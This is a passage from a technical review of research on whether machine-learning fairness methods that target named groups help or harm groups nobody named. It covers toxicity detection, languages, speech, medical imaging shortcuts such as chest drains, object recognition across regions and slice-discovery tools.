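With the strong penalty, logit pairing removed almost 99% of the gap for the training terms but only about 16% for the held-out terms. The placeholder eliminated the gap for the listed terms and had almost no effect on the others, since it only hides the words on a list. When logit pairing applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, the gap fell to 0.012 for training terms but was 0.095 for held-out terms, slightly larger than with standard training.

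A model can have a smaller gap without being more accurate. Among toxic test comments that mentioned an identity, the strongly penalised model missed 83 that the standard model caught, and caught 20 that the standard model missed. The correction also raised the predicted toxicity of "Some people are Christian", which contains a held-out term, from 4% to 14%. That score is still too low for the classifier to flag the sentence, but it moved in the wrong direction.

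Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, designed a method called GetFair for identities not seen in training. It learns to filter information about the targeted identity out of the model's representation of a post. A second network generates the filter from the identity's name, so names with similar meanings get similar filters. The researchers trained GetFair with two identities left out and compared it with five other debiasing methods.

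| Identities left out | Accuracy of GetFair | Accuracy of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim and white people | 73.7% | 50.7% to 68.9% |
| Women and Black people | 77.8% | 43.5% to 71.0% |

The comparison does not include a classifier without debiasing, so these figures can't measure transfer. A more informative comparison is between GetFair with and without the part that keeps filters similar for similar identities. In the test that left out Muslim and white people, removing this part raised a measure of unequal error rates from 0.004 to 0.043 and hardly changed F1. Similarity to known identities thus seems to help with fairness on new ones. However, GetFair needs the name of the identity when it classifies a post, so it can't protect a group that nobody has named by then.

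Evaluations can also leave out small groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses 20,000 test comments but, to keep its estimates stable, does not report results for identities with fewer than 50 comments, including Hindus and atheists. This is statistically reasonable, but harm to these groups would not appear in the scores.

### Languages left out of training

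Languages offer a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model to do better on its worst languages and then test it on others. In *Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing with Worst-Case Aware Automated Curriculum Learning*, de Lhoneux, Zhang and Søgaard (2022) did this for parsing, the task of working out which words in a sentence depend on which others. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on 13 languages and tested them on 30 others.

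At each step, the method has probability φ of training on the language with the highest loss. Otherwise, it picks a language at random, favouring those with higher losses. The scores below are the average percentages of words for which the parser found both the correct parent word and the correct grammatical relation.

| Training | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Languages sampled in proportion to their data | 35.0 | 41.9 |
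| Languages sampled equally | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| Higher-loss languages favoured (φ = 0) | 36.4 | 42.1 |
| Half of steps on the worst language (φ = 0.5) | 36.1 | 42.3 |
| Every step on the worst language (φ = 1) | 36.1 | 42.3 |

The benefit transferred to withheld languages, although the gains were small. The best version beat the best ordinary sampling method by 1.2 points with mBERT and 0.4 with XLM-R, and both differences were statistically significant. With mBERT, favouring difficult languages worked slightly better than always training on the worst one.

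De Lhoneux and colleagues repeated the mBERT test with seven other sets of training languages, and the average improved every time. The gain ranged from 0.2 points for Romance languages plus Arabic to 1.5 for Romance languages plus Basque. They had expected the largest gains when one training language was very different from the rest, but the results did not follow a clear pattern.

Results varied between the test languages behind these averages. The method consistently helped Breton and Swiss German, but it always hurt Belarusian, which had the highest score under ordinary training. Shifting training towards harder groups can therefore lower performance on a withheld group that is already doing well. The pretraining data for mBERT and XLM-R also included text in some of the 30 languages, so not all of them were completely new to the models.

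Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, also looked at the worst withheld language. They started from *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt to a new language from a few examples. The ordinary version minimises average loss over the training languages, while their minimax version minimises loss on the worst one. They tested both versions on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in 14 withheld languages and on question answering in eight. Each cell shows the ordinary version first and the minimax version second.

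| Task | Labelled examples in the new language | Average score | Score on the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging (F1) | 0 | 51.5 → 51.8 | 24.1 → 20.4 |
| Tagging (F1) | 20 | 69.5 → 69.6 | 44.9 → 45.8 |
| Question answering (exact match) | 0 | 46.6 → 48.3 | 42.8 → 41.0 |
| Question answering (exact match) | 20 | 52.0 → 53.5 | 48.2 → 49.2 |

With no examples of the new language, minimax training, which optimises for the worst-performing training language, raised the average score but lowered the score on the worst withheld language in both tasks. In tagging, a version with a different optimiser had a larger trade-off, with an average of 52.5 and a worst score of 16.4. However, when Ponti and colleagues scored question answering by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, minimax training raised the worst score from 51.1 to 53.1.

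With 20 labelled examples, minimax training did better on every measure in the table. However, a language with labelled examples is no longer unanticipated, because somebody has already identified it and collected data.

### Speech recognition and accents

In speech recognition, improving one group can harm others for another reason. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) found that Group DRO can give too much weight to the wrong language, because longer recordings tend to have higher losses. In one set of languages, Spanish had many long recordings and so received a large weight, although it was already among the languages the model recognized most accurately. This left too little weight for the other languages.

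Their remedy compares batches of about the same total duration and slows the growth of weights that are already large. Group DRO multiplies a language's weight q by exp(η · loss), where η is the step size. CTC-DRO instead multiplies it by

exp( η · loss / (q + α) )

When two languages have the same loss, a small α makes q grow more slowly for the language whose q is already larger. Across five sets of languages, this reduced the error rate on the worst language by up to 47.1% compared with ordinary training, and the average error rate by up to 32.9%. These are gains on named groups, because the groups were the training languages.

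Results for accents often have the same limitation. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) applies Group DRO and other methods to conversations in 26 varieties of English. It compares the methods by average error and the gap between the best and worst results. Neither measure separates out results for accents absent from training.

### Preference training across user groups

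Developers also train language models on people's preferences between answers, and groups of users may disagree about which answer is better. Several methods try to serve the least satisfied group:

- *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts DPO to minimise the worst group's loss. In simulations, it had a lower maximum error across groups than ordinary training.
- *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers groups during training. In its comparisons, Group DRO and JTT also outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.
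- *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to choose films for clusters of users, and compares accuracy on the best and worst clusters.

The maximum error and the gap between clusters are calculated for groups that the methods used in training, so they do not measure transfer to other users. The film experiment tested a new condition by offering more films than in training, but it did not test a new group of users.

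There is less reason to expect transfer here than in toxicity detection, because users can disagree even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose a model can't distinguish between its users and has to give them all either short or long answers. Group A makes up 80% of the training users and group B the other 20%. Groups C and D are absent from training.

| Group | Members who prefer short answers | Satisfied if all answers are short | Satisfied if half are short |
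|---|---|---|---|
| A (named) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| B (named) | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| C (withheld) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| D (withheld) | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Standard training would make every answer short, which satisfies 76% of the training users. Training for the worst group would make half the answers short and raise that group's satisfaction from 20% to 50%. It would also lower satisfaction by 40 points in group C and raise it by 30 points in group D. A model that could infer a user's preference from the conversation might avoid this conflict.

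### Small models and current ones

All the spillover and transfer figures above come from models with about eight billion parameters or fewer. The oldest, from Garg and colleagues, are for small convolutional networks, and the language experiments used models from 2018 and 2019. These figures are a poor guide to the size of any effect in today's leading models, which are much larger and trained on a far wider range of tasks.

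Improving one group or category may harm the others less in stronger models. Chand and colleagues found that models with fewer parameters generally lost more coherence. In the BBQ tests, Qwen was the most accurate model before the gender training, and its loss on ambiguous questions about physical appearance was much smaller than Mistral's or Llama's. But the ten models in the first comparison had at most seven billion parameters, and the three in the second were similar in size.

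Larger models do not necessarily have smaller gaps between groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares three sizes of Whisper, a speech recognition model, by dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's.

| Model | Ratio between ethnic groups | Ratio between accents |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 4.04 | 3.23 |
| Whisper medium | 3.28 | 3.15 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.13 | 5.34 |

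The ratio can rise even if every group's error rate falls, and nobody trained the larger models specifically to close the ethnicity gap, so this is not a transfer effect. Still, a developer who tracked only ethnicity would have seen steady improvement and missed the widening gap between accents.

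## Evidence from hospitals and other real-world data

In medical imaging, one diagnosis often covers several conditions that look different on a scan. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised subsets like these. A model can have an excellent overall score and still perform poorly on one of these subsets.

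Field studies examine real overlooked groups and real new sites. However, few include a matched model trained without the intervention on named groups, and many involve no intervention at all. Most therefore show that developers missed a group, but not whether work on named groups helped or harmed that group.

### Overlooked subtypes on X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for hidden subsets in three ways. In *schema completion*, a radiologist draws up a fuller list of subtypes and labels the test images accordingly. In *error auditing*, a radiologist looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. The third way is to cluster the images automatically. The first two produced these results:

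| Task | Method | All cases | Overlooked subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Schema completion | 98.1% detected | Subtle fractures: 90.0% detected |
| Hip fracture | Schema completion | 98.1% detected | Fractures of the neck of the thigh bone: 91.1% detected |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | Schema completion | AUC 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease: AUC 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | Error auditing | AUC 0.87 | Patients without a chest drain: AUC 0.77 |

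The hip model had an overall AUC of 0.994 and missed only about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of the missed fractures were in the neck of the thigh bone, although this subtype made up only an eighth of the total. The model missed about 9% of fractures of this subtype, compared with a containment bound of 15%, the rate if every missed fracture had been of this subtype. The figure for subtle fractures is rough, because the model missed about four of only 38.

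The low score for degenerative joint disease may instead be due to wrong labels. The dataset's "abnormal" label covered only 60% of the cases that a radiologist identified, compared with 92% of the fractures. Giving this group more weight in training would also give more weight to its wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the gap clinically unimportant because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

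The result for collapsed lungs is more worrying because about 80% of the cases in the test set already had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition by letting out the trapped air. The AUC on those cases was 0.94, but a radiologist who reviewed the model's errors found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if a drain was present and 60% of the time if not. The overall score mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, so it overstates how well the model would do on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

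Other models have the same weakness. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) tested CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, on outside data. It performed poorly on collapsed lungs without drains, and its scores rose with the share of patients who had drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that every model it tested did better on images with drains.

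Labelling drains is fairly easy once somebody has thought to check for them, which is the harder step. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent built a detector that found every drain in a held-out test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The researchers then used it to label drains in datasets that lacked those labels.

### A gap between the sexes on chest X-rays

In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models could be more accurate for one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Some researchers suspected that breast tissue was obscuring the lungs. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) examined this explanation and the balance of the training data using two public datasets, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

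Weng and colleagues trained models on sets of chest X-rays that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, then tested them on equal numbers of men and women. The mix strongly affected the results for some diseases. But for collapsed lungs, the models did better on men in the NIH data even when they had trained only on women, while in CheXpert they did better on women. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, didn't close the gap. A biological cause should have had a similar effect in both datasets, so they concluded that something specific to each dataset was mainly responsible.

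Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely explanation. They used a form of slice discovery, clustering the images to find sets on which the model did unusually well or badly. These sets differed in how many images showed a chest drain. The model also gave images with drains a higher probability of a collapsed lung, regardless of the patient's sex and of whether the lung had collapsed.

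Drains were not equally common in men and women. The first two rows below show the share of CheXpert patients who had one. The last row gives the AUC of a hypothetical model based only on whether a patient has a drain, calculated as (1 + first-row share − second-row share) / 2.

| CheXpert patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Without a collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |
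| AUC of a drain-only model | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The shortcut favours women here because it causes more false alarms among men. In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. If drains were equally common in men and women without a collapsed lung, the shortcut would favour men. Both gaps would then be in the direction that Weng and colleagues observed.

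Olesen and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting CheXpert test images so that drains were equally common in men and women. The difference in AUC was significant on ordinary test images (p < 0.001) but not on the balanced ones (p > 0.1). This is good but not conclusive evidence that drains cause much of the gap in CheXpert, because only 972 cases had drain labels and a real difference may not be significant in a small sample. The clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases, which Olesen and colleagues did not investigate further.

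For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they suspected the wires of heart monitors (ECG). They labelled 100 images from each of four clusters:

| Images | Wires visible, worst cluster | Wires visible, best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The model apparently uses the wires as a sign of disease. However, Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the balanced test for wires, so the idea that wires explain the difference between men and women is still a hypothesis.

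Balancing the training data by sex leaves the link between drains and collapsed lungs intact. Alloula and colleagues modelled their grouping experiment on this case, and balancing the groups with the visible gap did not help those groups either. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Olesen and colleagues trained a model to rely less on drains, so their results don't show how much doing so would help women, men or untreated patients.

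*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examined a model that classifies small regions of a mammogram as normal or abnormal. The model was more likely to miss architectural distortion, a subtle disruption of the breast's normal structure, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, so a developer who named only racial groups could have overlooked the problem.

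### Differences inside coarse ethnic categories

American hospitals often record race in broad categories such as "Asian", which covers both Indian and Chinese patients. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses more detailed data from 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. It divides four broad categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) into 26 narrower groups, such as Korean, Cape Verdean, Salvadoran and Brazilian. Patients who gave only a broad category formed a group of their own.

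The researchers trained logistic regression models to predict three outcomes: hospital admission, a critical outcome (death or a move to intensive care) and a return visit within 72 hours. They scored each model on four measures, including AUC and the false positive and false negative rates. For each combination of outcome and measure, they compared the standard deviation of the scores across the four broad categories with the average standard deviation across the narrower groups inside them. The variation inside the categories was larger in nine of the 12 comparisons, and sometimes more than twice as large.

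Small groups give noisier estimates, which could exaggerate the variation inside categories. To check this, Movva and colleagues shrank the broad categories to the average size of the narrower groups. The same nine comparisons still showed more variation inside the categories than between them.

Some of these differences reflect how common an outcome is, not how well the model ranks patients by risk. The model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for Brazilian patients, who were hospitalized less often than White patients as a whole. In all 12 combinations of outcome and broad category, the false-positive rate for at least one narrower group differed significantly from the category's overall rate. AUC, which does not depend directly on how common the outcome is, showed a significant difference for at least one narrower group in only six combinations.

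Movva and colleagues found no significant correlation, on any measure, between a group's size and how well the model predicted hospital admission or critical outcomes for that group. They also found that patients with the same symptoms and medical history had different risks depending on their group. If the model's inputs don't identify the groups, giving one group more weight in training could therefore make predictions worse for another.

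A score for a broad category guarantees less about the smaller groups within it. Korean patients account for about 4% of visits by Asian patients. By the containment bound, the model could be wrong about every Korean patient unless its error rate for Asian patients as a whole is below about 4%.

Movva and colleagues used data from a single hospital, and 92% of its White patients reported no narrower group, so the pattern could differ elsewhere. They measured differences within broad categories but did not train a model to improve results for those categories, so they did not test whether such gains transfer to the narrower groups.

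In *DuetMoE*, Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to improve results both between and within named groups. Their method adapts an image model to each group and also uses clinical information about the individual patient. They evaluated it partly by the 25th percentile of the Dice score within each group, which is the score that a quarter of the group's patients fall below. Dice measures how well the area marked by a model overlaps with the correct one. The 25th percentile was up to 11.5 points higher than with the strongest competing method. A developer can calculate it without knowing what the badly served patients have in common. However, the comparison is with other methods, so it doesn't measure transfer.

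### Whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital

The largest study with matched models is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston and tested them on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered every combination of the following:

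- four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung, or recognising that an X-ray shows no abnormality;
- four attributes: age, race, sex, and race and sex combined;
- six training methods, including standard training, resampling and Group DRO;
- 12 settings for each method, with three runs of each.

The *fairness gap* here is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model misses. For the "no abnormality" task, it is the difference in how often the model declares an ill patient healthy.

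At the Boston hospital, the miss rate for an enlarged heart under standard training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some models trained with Group DRO or other methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, on the "no abnormality" task, models with smaller gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups and a lower F1.

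A model's overall AUC in Boston predicted its AUC on outside data well, but its fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict its gap on outside data. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two gaps for each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

| Correlation between the two gaps | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

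The correlation between models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lung by age, to −0.50 or lower, for collapsed lungs by race and sex. Where it was negative, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

A gap can appear at a new site because the change affects one group more than another:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change in error for group 1 − change in error for group 2)

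Yang and colleagues give the example of a standard model trained on the Californian data to recognise X-rays with no abnormality. In California, it wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer has to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital, so Yang and colleagues tested eight selection rules that used only data from the training hospital. They first excluded models whose AUC was too far below the best standard model's. They then compared each rule's choice with the model that had the smallest gap on the outside data, averaging over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

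The best rule was to choose the model whose internal features revealed the least about the patient's group. To measure this, the researchers froze the features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. This rule led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, *domain-adversarial training* (DANN) performed best on average. A second network learns to predict the patient's group from the features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult.

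These results support removing information about named groups, but the evidence is limited. The 42 combinations reuse the same five datasets, and only the one from California records race. The reported error rates use a decision threshold set separately for each model on each dataset, which requires labelled cases from the new hospital. A smaller gap also doesn't mean that anyone receives a better diagnosis. The published analysis of new sites concentrates on gaps, but since the study includes standard models, researchers could use its design to measure the transfer effect, for instance by comparing the miss rates of Group DRO and standard training among elderly patients in Spain.

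Removing group information can also discard information that is useful for prediction. If a disease is more common in men, for example, features that help predict the disease will also carry information about sex. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing group information can create new bias. One of its experiments removes half the CheXpert images of women with a disease, which makes sex more predictive of the diagnosis. The experiment uses the same altered distribution for training and testing, so it doesn't contradict the results on new hospitals.

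### External validations from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies confirm that models often do worse at new sites, but few examine subgroups in detail. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients they detect, stayed above 85% in most tests. Training on data from several centres improved results at new sites, as did adding synthetic images, which raised one model's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. However, this gain was measured across all patients together, not within subgroups.

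*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their models at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 tested a remedy prospectively, on new patients.

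Commercial products also vary in performance between sites, as *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) found when it tested one at several centres in two countries. The study used CT scans to establish the correct diagnosis and kept the manufacturer's threshold fixed, as it might be in ordinary use. The system did best on conspicuous problems such as collapsed lungs and fractures, and missed more of the subtle or diffuse ones. The result for collapsed lungs is encouraging, but it would be more informative if it were reported separately for patients with and without chest drains.

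*FairGen* (2026) used synthetic images to make medical models fairer, then tested the method on three outside collections of skin photographs, brain scans and chest X-rays. Accuracy remained competitive with other methods, but there were trade-offs between the fairness measures. The researchers describe this as evidence from benchmarks, not validation in clinical use. The commercial test was also retrospective, so neither study followed a corrected model after deployment to see which patients it failed.

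### Household objects around the world

Object recognition across world regions provides a similar test outside medicine. Researchers have long measured progress in object recognition on ImageNet and related benchmarks, which contain few deliberate tests of regional differences. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) examined whether this progress had narrowed the gaps in accuracy between regions. They tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects: DollarStreet, with 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 from six regions.

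For each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet, models gained about 1.4 points on standard benchmarks of sketches, artistic renditions and unusual poses, but only 0.5 on the household objects in DollarStreet. The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on DollarStreet was more than three times as large for the strongest models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, better ImageNet performance did not predict a smaller gap.

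Accuracy on DollarStreet improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe, so general progress carried over to images from African households even as the gap widened. Part of the widening is to be expected, because a model that recognises few objects anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. The 98 models differ in architecture, size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single change.

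Richards and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that comes closer to a controlled experiment. They tested versions of ResNet-50 trained with five general robustness techniques, none of which targets a region. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst regions.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Gap on DollarStreet | Gap on GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 15.2 | 5.0 |
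| Deep AugMix | 76.7% | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Texture debiasing | 76.7% | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.4% | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 16.1 | 4.4 |

All five techniques raised accuracy on ImageNet, but only AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of an image, narrowed both gaps. The other four narrowed one gap and widened the other, so a developer who used only one of the two collections could have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

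Training on images from more places had a much larger effect. Richards and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained model on DollarStreet and tested the model on both collections.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Gap between regions |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% → 76.8% | 17.1 → 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% → 77.0% | 4.9 → 1.6 points |

The GeoDE result is the most relevant because the refitting used no GeoDE images. If the gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions, as Richards and colleagues define it, then every region's accuracy rose by at least five points. No region could have been above 70.3% (the average plus the gap) before the refit, or below 75.3% (the average minus the gap) after it.

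This is a positive transfer effect on a new dataset, compared with the same model before refitting. But DollarStreet also covers Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, so the GeoDE regions were not entirely new to the refitted layer. Training on photographs of household objects could also have improved the model's accuracy on GeoDE, regardless of where the photographs were taken. Refitting the layer on an equal number of household photographs from Europe alone would have shown how much of the gain depended on geographic variety.

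## Searching a trained model for groups nobody named

A developer can also look for neglected groups after training. The radiologist who noticed that a model missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains found the problem by reading through its mistakes. *Slice discovery* tools automate part of this work. They search for *slices*, or sets of examples with something in common, on which a trained model does badly, and they don't need labels for whatever the examples share. After a successful search, the developer can name the previously unanticipated group, measure the model's performance on it and correct the model's errors.

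### How the search works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented a tool of the same name that finds slices and describes them in words. A complete search with Domino has four steps:

1. Convert each held-out image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that similar images have similar numbers. Domino does this with a separate model such as CLIP, which can embed text in the same way.
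2. Sort the images into clusters that have similar embeddings, labels and predictions.
3. Describe each cluster. Domino takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase, out of thousands, that best matches the difference.
4. Collect new examples that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. Domino leaves this step to the developer.

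When Domino forms the clusters, the probability that an example belongs to slice j is proportional to

P(slice j) · P(embedding | j) · P(label | j)^γ · P(prediction | j)^γ

If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on what the images look like. A larger γ favours slices with one kind of mistake, such as collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy.

New examples are necessary because the search disproportionately returns examples the model gets wrong. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool might return only the other 10%, and the developer would conclude that the model fails on all such photographs.

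An earlier tool, Spotlight, looks for one bad region at a time instead of dividing up the whole dataset. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the audited model's own features as the embedding. They place a centre μ among the examples and give example i, with embedding xᵢ, the weight

kᵢ = max( 1 − τ · |xᵢ − μ|², 0 )

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The tool then moves the centre and adjusts τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum size. CVaR training also looks for the worst subpopulation of a minimum size, but a spotlight must cover examples that lie close together.

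That requirement clearly changed the results on Amazon product reviews. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a four- or five-star rating. The first spotlight instead picked out reviews in Spanish. The model had been trained only on English and consistently classified these reviews as negative.

Plumb and colleagues' own tool, PlaneSpot, compresses the model's features to two dimensions, because clusters are usually easier to find in fewer dimensions. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, clusters the resulting points, and ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

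### Tests with planted failures

Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and count how many a tool finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made models fail on a slice of the data that was rare in training, lacked a cue that usually went with the label, or had many wrong labels. Their tool, Domino, accurately identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase for describing a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure.

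Domino did worse on the failures most relevant to shortcuts. On photographs where the slice lacked a usual cue, a simple baseline that sorted examples by true label and prediction outperformed Domino's clustering. This is probably because a model with a strong shortcut makes most of its mistakes on examples without the cue, so its false negatives are already close to the right slice. The main score also covers only the ten examples that a tool ranks highest, so it is weak evidence of whether the tool found the whole slice.

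Plumb and colleagues used a stricter test. They generated images of simple shapes and trained models to say whether a square was present, deliberately mislabeling one to three kinds of image in the training data. The models were almost always wrong on those kinds and about 99% accurate elsewhere. They counted a planted failure as recovered if at least 80% of the images in a tool's relevant clusters belonged to the failure and those clusters together contained at least 80% of its images. In a second test, on photographs of everyday scenes, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

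| Tool | Planted failures recovered, shapes | Planted failures recovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even with the easier criterion, every tool recovered far fewer failures on photographs. The tools also did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged two into one cluster. Most had more trouble with narrowly defined failures, such as "elephants with people", than with broader ones, such as "zebras". Unanticipated groups are often narrow, and a model may have several, so these averages could overstate how well the tools would find them. However, failures that come from wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally.

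### Whether people can use the results

A cluster of photographs is only useful if somebody can work out what it shows. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. The researchers, who included the developers of PlaneSpot, used an ordinary object recognition model with no planted failures. They showed each student 12 sets of 20 images, which came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's mistakes. The students described the group on which they thought the model did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza".

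Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
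| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only Domino did significantly better than a random selection of mistakes. PlaneSpot had recovered more planted failures than Domino on photographs, so a method's success at recovering planted failures doesn't guarantee that people will draw the right conclusions from its results.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fitted most of the images in a slice. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those tools' slices. A description could fit the images and still be wrong if, for instance, they all showed broccoli on pizza but the model recognised most other broccoli on pizza. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the two tools' slices.

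The participants were students who looked at everyday objects for less than an hour, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. But a developer who acts on an unchecked description has a substantial chance of correcting a problem that doesn't exist, and the correction could harm other groups.

Language models can write the descriptions, or propose groups after reading captions and records. Johnson and colleagues mention earlier work in which machine-written descriptions were often nonsensical, but that work dates from 2022 and is a poor guide to current models. A better model would still have the broccoli problem, because the tool may have chosen unrepresentative images. Yang, Lee and colleagues used a stronger check for SpuriVerse, generating images with and without each suspected cue.

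### Chance findings

Searching many slices produces false discoveries even if the model is equally good on all of them. Suppose a developer divides a test set into 1,000 slices of 100 images. The model's true error rate is 10% on 990 of the slices and 25% on the other ten. The developer flags any slice with 18 or more errors. Each of the 990 slices with a 10% error rate has a 1% chance of being flagged, so about ten of them will be. The last column shows how many of the flagged slices would reach 18 errors again in a fresh sample of 100 images each.

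| True error rate | Slices | Flagged, on average | Flagged again on fresh images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 10 | 9.6 | 9.3 |

About half of the flagged slices are therefore false discoveries. They average almost 19 errors in the first sample, so they look nearly twice as bad as they are. Retesting them on the same images would give the same wrong answer, but almost all of them can be identified as false by testing on fresh images. Slice discovery makes the problem worse because it draws slice boundaries around the errors.

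### Audits that test many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods that allow for the number of groups. They need only a model's predictions on held-out data. For each group G, they estimate the disparity

ε(G) = (average of a chosen measure in G) − (target value)

The measure could be the error rate, for example, and the target could be the error rate of the whole population.

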